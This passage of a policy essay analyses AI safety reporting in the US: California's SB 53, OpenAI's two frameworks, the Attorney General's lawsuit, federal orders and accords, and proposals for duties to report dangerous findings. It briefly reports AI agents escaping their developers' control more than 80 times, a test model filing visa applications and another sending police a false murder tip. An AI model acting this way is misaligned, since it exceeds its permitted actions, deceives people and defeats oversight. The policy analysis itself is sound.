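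The complaint is weak for cyberattacks because OpenAI's definition of Tier 3 for them is almost identical to its definition of Critical, so readers of the Astra announcement could work out the tier. It is also weak for manipulation because the framework calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and doesn't define any tiers.

The argument is strongest for loss of control. The framework has three tiers for that risk, but the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI used in its system cards, has no such category. OpenAI could reply that it promised to use tiers only "where appropriate and practicable" and never expressly promised to publish them. But SB 53 separately requires a summary of the assessments made under the framework and their results. If OpenAI assessed Astra for loss of control, readers should have been able to find the conclusion, and if it did not, it would have trouble showing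 that it followed its framework.

OpenAI has two frameworks, and it has designated the newer one, the Frontier Governance Framework, as the one that SB 53 requires. The other, the Preparedness Framework, contains the rules that made OpenAI tighten security around Astra in August, including the instruction to halt development if it has not specified adequate safeguards. The Frontier Governance Framework states only that a model "may be approved" for continued development if its remaining risk is acceptable. California therefore probably cannot use SB 53 to enforce OpenAI's strongest promise about unreleased models.

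### The Attorney General's lawsuit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. The caption of the complaint cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53. The case may still involve SB 53, because an unfair competition claim can rely on violations of other laws.

The complaint alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, misled the public about its precautions and failed to follow its own internal policies. According to the state, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents. The state says its subpoenas produced mostly public information and redacted messages.

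These are allegations, and OpenAI disputes the suit. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem every major AI lab has identified. That may be true, and it would be a good argument for applying the same reporting rule to everyone. The count of 80 came out in an investigation after a public scandal. If SB 53 had required companies to report every serious loss of control, the state might have had the first reports before the attack on Hugging Face.

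Unlike SB 53, the older laws also allow the Attorney General to ask for a court order to stop the risky testing. Getting an order would take time and could depend on a judge's view of technical evidence, but the order could restrict a company's internal work as well as its products.

No fine under SB 53 appears to be public yet. Three violations would cost OpenAI at most $3 million. In the EU, a company with $20 billion in annual turnover could face a fine of $600 million.

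### Cost, secrecy and reports written by lawyers

Companies complain most about the cost of following several sets of rules. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, made this argument against two California laws on AI auditors, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Three reporting deadlines for one incident are a burden while engineers are still trying to contain it. But SB 53 lets companies reuse their system cards, its heavier duties apply only to companies with large revenues, and OpenAI used one framework of about 20 pages for both California and the EU. The cost is small for companies that spend billions on training, although better tests would cost more than the paperwork.

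A federal standard could remove some of the duplication. California can accept equivalent federal rules for incident reports, and Davis Polk, a law firm, notes that New York's office can too. SB 53 also does not apply where federal law overrides it. Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by mid-November, and a federal executive order against state AI laws does not itself override them, as JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* explains. Companies therefore still have to follow the state laws.

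A more serious objection is that the reports are secret. SB 53 exempts incident reports and summaries on internal use from the state's public records law. From 2027 the emergency office will publish a yearly report of anonymous, combined figures. The office decided that the attack on Hugging Face, the best-known AI incident of 2026, did not qualify, so the first report could leave it out.

The legislature kept such reports confidential because releasing them could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. This reason is convincing for an unrepaired software flaw or a method of escaping a sandbox. It is much less convincing for the date of an incident, the company's name and the kind of failure, which customers need and attackers can hardly use. Confidentiality may also make companies more candid, but SB 53 limits this effect because it does not stop the Attorney General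 from using a report against the company that filed it.

Critics also fear that lawyers will end up writing the safety reports. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has its legal department oversee updates and decide which are necessary, and much of the text describes what OpenAI "may" do. SB 53 encourages such noncommittal wording, because a company can be fined for breaking a precise promise but not for declining to make one. The Midas Project complains in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that companies are "writing the (largely inadequate) standards they’re graded against".

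Under the law, even a vague framework gives the state something to enforce. A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish its reasons within 30 days, which should make it harder to drop a promise quietly. It also risks a fine for misleading statements. These rules improve on purely voluntary reporting, but they don't give a company any reason to make its next framework more precise. The most direct remedy is for someone other than the company to set the minimum standard, as the EU code partly does.

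On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed the two laws on auditors, which set criteria for independent verifiers and require a state register by 2029, but SB 53 still doesn't require a developer to hire an auditor. Later that month he ordered state agencies to draw up new safety rules, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). On 18 November the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the next steps towards mandatory standards and oversight. To close the gap that the Astra models exposed, those standards would have to apply while a company is still testing a model, and require the company to report a dangerous result within days.

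## US federal policy and proposals for a duty to report dangerous findings

The US government once had a rule that covered models still in training. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), required companies to report on the training of their most powerful models, who held the weights, and the results of red-team tests. According to *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), the order initially covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold California later chose, and set a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on genetic sequences.

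The duty was binding because the order used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government demand information from companies for national defence. But Kolt and colleagues point out that the order did not specify the exact content or format of the reports. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule under which companies would report every quarter. It had not finished the rule when Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025 and revoked the order the same day, ending the duty after less than fifteen months. Any president can revoke an executive order, so companies have little reason to plan their testing around one.

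### Early access by agreement

Federal policy then relied on voluntary arrangements. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI evaluate early versions of their models, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. On 2 June Trump signed an order that set up a general scheme, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026).

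*President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Taft, says the order directed officials to develop classified tests of cyber abilities and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers could then ask whether a model qualified, give the government early access to it and help choose the "trusted partners" who would get it next. Officials had until 1 August to design the scheme, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*.

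Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) gives the early access period as "up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners". Thirty days is therefore a maximum, which is less demanding than the usual summary, "30 days' early access", suggests. A company that handed over its model for two days would still be taking part. The lobbying firm BGR wrote in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that an earlier version had set the period at 90 days, and called the cut a minor win for the industry.

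Access to a model gives officials better evidence than a company's report, because they can run their own tests. But the order's tests cover only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might never qualify. The scheme is also designed around releases, so the order gave officials no right to examine GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI dropped before any release.

Outsiders can't check whether companies follow the scheme, because the government kept its terms confidential. On 9 September, a group of advocacy organisations asked Trump to publish the terms (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The order rules out mandatory licensing, but BGR reported a general fear in the industry that a voluntary system would later become compulsory. That fear looked reasonable within a month, when officials had forced Claude Fable 5 off the market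 and asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of checks that each company should set up:

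- Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from breaking into other systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

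The first layer improves on the June order because it applies during training and includes biological and chemical risks. However, the auditor reports its findings to the company's own directors. According to Mascellino, the accord does not require anyone to send them to the government or publish them. An honest audit could still change a company's decisions, but the public would have no more evidence than before.

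Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord does state that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Each company agreed to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The last commitment is weaker. The companies only "will aim" to have a board committee meet by the end of January, according to a Reuters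 story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract. The January standards are also internal, so six companies could set six different minimums. The deadlines are still useful because anyone can ask on 1 January which auditor a company has hired and what the auditor may examine.

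### "Not optional"

The administration made its strongest demand so far in response to incidents involving Anthropic's models. In October Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form, one in May and 19 in August. Another of its models had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) prints the task force's full response of 9 October, in which its leaders wrote that all AI companies must report incidents immediately and repair the harm, and that this was "not optional".

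The statement cites no law and names no penalty. It covers only incidents, so it would not have applied to OpenAI's finding in August that GPT-6 Astra might be Critical. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called the statement a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI companies.

The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. This started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for settling how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, will build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force also ordered the president's science advisers to study AI risk, but did not discuss new laws or rules.

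The White House AI task force may leave the standards to the industry. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, writes that the task force's chair, Jay Clayton, may let companies set up a self-regulatory organisation. American stockbrokers already work under one, which can fine or expel them because federal law and a federal regulator back it. An AI body without similar backing could only ask its members to comply.

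| Federal measure | What it asks of companies | Legal force on companies |
|---|---|---|
| Order of October 2023 | Report on training, weights and red-team results | Binding until January 2025 |
| Order of 2 June 2026 | Give early access to some models | None |
| Accord of 29 September 2026 | Set up controls, audits and board oversight | None |
| Task force statement of 9 October 2026 | Report incidents immediately | None stated |
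| Dates agreed on 3 December 2026 | Hire auditors and set minimum standards | None |

A company that breaks a nonbinding promise can still face legal consequences. If it advertised outside audits but never hired an auditor, the FTC would have a clear deception case. Companies also know that the Commerce Department has used export controls against a model once. These pressures probably make most companies cooperate, but they don't establish what a company should report, and officials can apply them selectively.

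### Two designs from 2024

Researchers had proposed more careful systems two years earlier. Kolt and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google DeepMind, wanted AI companies to report regularly and give each recipient the information it needs. Only the government would receive commercially sensitive details, such as how a company trains its models. The government, other developers and independent experts would receive test results, evidence of dangerous abilities, reports of incidents and near misses, and descriptions of safeguards. Examples of dangerous abilities include a model's ability to find and exploit software flaws, copy itself to other computers, and give instructions for obtaining a pandemic pathogen.

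Other developers would get this information only if they contributed their own, which gives each company a reason to join. For a voluntary version, Kolt and colleagues suggest that companies pay a deposit and get it back gradually while they take part in good faith. But the deposit would shrink with each repayment, so companies would have to keep topping it up. If a company paid $100 million and got it back in ten equal parts, it would have only $10 million left to lose after the ninth, when its models would probably be much more dangerous than at the start.

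*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system in which anyone who discovers that a model has a dangerous ability, whether a developer, an outside tester or an official, would report it to a government coordinator. The coordinator would judge how urgent the report was and pass it to the agencies best able to prepare defences. The idea comes from cybersecurity, where a researcher who finds a software flaw privately tells someone who can get it fixed. The paper recommends that Congress name the coordinator and make clear in law how people outside government could report.

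Under this system, OpenAI would have reported its August finding to the coordinator, who could have warned the agencies that protect banks and power grids. If OpenAI had also made regular filings of the kind Kolt and colleagues describe, officials could have compared the finding with results for its earlier models. The two designs would therefore work better together.

Companies and governments have since built parts of both. In 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed to share information with each other about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying abilities. The June 2026 order created a clearinghouse in which the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA work with companies to find and repair software flaws (CGTN, 2026). The clearinghouse resembles the coordinator in O'Brien and colleagues' plan, but it deals with software flaws,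 not the abilities of the models that find them. Michael's planned system would also collect reports of things going wrong. Companies still have no federal duty to give early warning about a model's abilities, which was the main point of the 2024 plan.

### Bills in Congress and Amodei's proposal

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would go furthest towards compulsory testing. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to take part and provide anything requested under it, and could not deploy a model until they had complied. The fine would be at least $1 million a day, whereas California's maximum is $1 million for a single violation.

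As introduced, the bill required companies to take part in the testing, but a company that did so could still release its model even if the results were alarming. An earlier bill, which Mitt Romney and four other senators introduced in December 2024, would have created a Commerce Department office to review the most powerful models before deployment. It lapsed about two weeks later, when that Congress ended.

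The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would instead protect employees who report security weaknesses or legal violations involving AI. This would help most when a company knows of a danger and hides it, but it would not address tests that the company never ran.

Congress has passed none of these bills, and any still pending when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. The White House has its own proposal for a federal law, which would override state AI laws and create no new regulatory bodies, according to a machine-generated summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). If Congress overrode state laws without creating a federal reporting duty, it could remove the only reporting laws that now bind AI companies in the United States.

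In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a law that would let the government block unsafe releases. Anthropic would have to obey this law too, although a large company can cope with a review more easily than a small one. That same month, the Commerce Department used a law written for other purposes to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5. A specific statute could have specified what evidence the government needed and how the company could appeal.

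### Which finding triggers a report

The proposals differ most in what starts the process:

| Proposal | What triggers a report | When | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of 2023 | Amount of computing used in training | Ongoing | Commerce Department |
| Kolt and colleagues | Test results, dangerous abilities, incidents and near misses | Left open | Government, and partly experts and other developers |
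| O'Brien and colleagues | Discovery of a dangerous ability | Early | Government coordinator |
| Hawley and Blumenthal | Amount of computing used in training | Before deployment | Energy Department |
| Task force statement | An incident | Immediately | Government and those affected |

Computing power is easy to measure, and a company can't avoid the trigger by testing its model poorly. But computing power is a weak indicator of danger. A developer could train a model skilled at hacking with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and many models above that threshold may be harmless.

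A duty triggered by a dangerous finding is more relevant, but it can give a company a reason not to test. Kolt and colleagues warned that a duty to disclose safety tests might deter some developers from testing rigorously. Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that a thorough test would reveal a reportable danger, and that reporting it would cost $50 million in delays and scrutiny. The expected cost of testing is then $10 million (0.2 × 50). If the company values knowing the answer at only $5 million, it will skip the test. A $1 million fine for skipping it would not change that decision. The fine would have to exceed $5 million, or $10 million if the regulator noticed only half of the missing tests.

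The law could instead require a report whenever a company *cannot rule out* a dangerous ability. Companies could then no longer avoid reporting by not testing, because without tests they could not rule anything out. Anthropic used this standard for Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI used it for Astra, which suggests that companies can work with it. The drawback is that officials might soon receive reports on every leading model, because good tests for ruling out danger are becoming scarce. Keeping the first report short would make this manageable.

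The law would also have to list the abilities itself. If it relied on each company's own thresholds, a company could reduce its duty to report by writing vague ones. Anthropic's policy had no cybersecurity threshold when the company withheld Claude Mythos Preview.

### How soon, and to whom

Kolt and colleagues left the timing open and asked whether it should depend on a date, such as a number of weeks before release, or on a model reaching some level of ability. A deadline tied to release leaves a gap because a company can use a model internally for months without releasing it. For a deadline tied to ability, as for New York's 72-hour deadline, much depends on when the period begins.

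For Astra, the due date of a 72-hour report would have depended on which finding started the countdown. OpenAI's staff decided on 6 August that they could not rule out the Critical level, so a deadline counted from then would have expired on 9 August. OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra was Critical. If it reached that conclusion the same day and the 72 hours started then, the report would have been due on 4 September, the day after the model became available to the public.

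A very short deadline also has drawbacks, because early results are often wrong and the people writing the report would be the same ones trying to understand the problem. The law could require a brief notice within three days of the first serious doubt and a full account a few weeks later. In the notice, the company would need to state only which ability it suspects the model has, how strong the evidence is, and how it is responding.

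Who receives the reports matters as much as the deadline. Kolt and colleagues say a government body should have secure systems, technical skill, the authority to respond, and independence before it receives such reports. No US body clearly has all four. CAISI has technical skill, but officials reportedly told it to stop publishing its evaluations, and it is part of the department that restricted Fable 5. The task force has political influence, but its leaders include the head of the FTC, which is investigating two of the companies that would report to the task force.

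US aviation separates receiving safety reports from punishing violations. Pilots report their own mistakes to a system run by NASA, which removes their names before it shares the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents. A similar system for AI could have a technical body receive reports and leave punishment to other agencies. Removing names would work less well, as Kolt and colleagues concede, because readers can sometimes recognise a developer from its tests, and only a few companies build the most capable models.

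### Safe harbours for findings

Kolt and colleagues suggest copying the safe harbours in environmental and financial regulation. For example, the US Environmental Protection Agency reduces fines for companies that discover a violation themselves and disclose it within 21 days. However, it generally excludes violations found through monitoring the law already requires, since the company had to look anyway. If an AI law required tests for dangerous capabilities and copied this exclusion, the protection would not cover the findings the law was meant to reveal.

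The case for protecting reports of dangerous findings is stronger than the case for protecting reports of incidents. A company that learns its unreleased model can break into a bank has not yet hurt anyone, so protecting its report takes nothing from a victim, whereas immunity for an actual break-in would. But if the company then released the model without proper safeguards, people harmed by the release should be able to use the report to show that the company knew the risk.

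### What the public learns

In the design by Kolt and colleagues, governments, developers and selected experts receive the information, and the public sees little of it directly. The task force told Anthropic to be fully open with "the entities involved and the public" but set no rules for what that meant. According to Curi and colleagues, Anthropic published a report the same evening, which confirmed several incidents without going into detail about the other government agencies involved.

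If reports were completely secret, customers and outside researchers couldn't tell whether the system works, and officials could ignore a serious report without anyone noticing. For most findings, as for California's incident reports, it would work for the law to make the basic facts public and keep the methods confidential until others have had time to respond. OpenAI published the basic facts about Astra within a day, and no harm seems to have followed.

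Disclosure is difficult when a model has a rare ability that nobody expected, because merely announcing it would tell others that it is possible. A regulator could delay publication of such findings for a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, and would have to give reasons for any extension.

### Whether the recipient can act

A regulator that can only read reports may learn of a danger but be unable to stop the release. The 2023 order had this weakness because it gave officials information but no new power to stop a model. Amodei's proposal would fix this for releases, but it would not by itself cover a model that a company keeps for its own staff. Some of the worst incidents so far happened during internal tests.

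Congress could give the government the power to object to a model's release or the power to approve it. If officials can only object, the company may go ahead unless they stop it, so an overworked office lets dangerous models through. If the company must wait for approval, the same office holds up harmless models. These delays are a serious problem because new models come out so quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 widely on 9 July, GPT-6 Astra 56 days later, and GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after that. A 90-day review of each model would have lasted longer than either gap.

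Letting officials object probably suits most models better than requiring their approval, if they get the test results early enough to act. Requiring approval is easier to justify for a model that its own developer rates at the highest danger level, since few models would qualify and a mistake could do great harm. In either case, officials should have to give their reasons in writing, and the restriction should expire unless they renew it.

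### The case against a duty to report

The most direct objection is that the reports themselves would be dangerous. A government office that collected accounts of every model's most harmful abilities would be an obvious target for foreign spies. In January 2024 hackers got into a similar collection, a CISA system holding security assessments that chemical plants had submitted under a federal programme. CISA found no evidence that the hackers took any data, but could not rule out that they had seen it. Kolt and colleagues add that the intended recipients might misuse the reports, for instance by turning a reported hacking method into a weapon.

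The risk is real, but its size depends on what companies send. A brief notice that a model may have crossed a threshold contains little that a thief could use, although spies could learn from it which company to target. Officials who need more detail could read it on the company's own computers. The companies already hold all the same information, so it could be stolen even without a report, which only adds a second place to steal it from.

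Opponents have stronger evidence of political misuse. An administration could use an honest report as an excuse to punish a company it dislikes, or approve a friendly company's model more quickly. The Pentagon's feud with Anthropic may have contributed to the order against Fable 5. A statute that let officials block models would give them more power to act on such motives.

Officials restricted both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 without a new statute, so declining to pass one leaves companies exposed to the same political pressure with fewer protections. A law would reduce that risk if it specified the grounds for restricting a model and let a court quickly review the decision. A law with a vague test, such as "national security concerns", could increase the risk.

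The burden of a reporting duty on smaller companies depends on the computing threshold. If a chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, a training run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $140 million. Any company that can pay for this can afford to write a report. The 2023 order set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for genetic models, which would cost about $140,000 to train on the same assumptions. A university laboratory or small biotechnology company could spend that but would have no compliance staff. A duty that covers such models should require much less paperwork, even though some of them may be dangerous.

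Some opponents object to the burden on large companies too. CGTN reported that David Sacks, who had advised Trump on AI, wrote shortly before the June order that "unnecessary regulation is the biggest threat to innovation in America". If American companies slow down and Chinese ones don't, the United States could lose its lead without making the world safer. This is a serious argument against long reviews, but a weak one against a three-day notice, which takes a few hours of staff time and does not itself delay anything.

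The government's lack of technical skill may be the hardest problem. Officials who can't judge a finding might panic over a trivial one, as they may have done with the Fable 5 jailbreak, or overlook a serious one. AI companies can pay experts far more than an agency can. Kolt and colleagues accept that governments would need significant time and talent to build this expertise, and they include funding for it in their description of a workable system.

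Governments can build the capacity to test AI models, as UK AISI's tests of Astra show, but UK AISI needed money, access to the models and staff whom the companies respected. Congress could pass a reporting law in a single session, while a competent office to read the reports would take years to build. If the law came first, the early reports would go to people who could do little with them. That is a good reason to start with brief notices and narrow powers, and to fund the testers before giving anyone a general power to approve releases.
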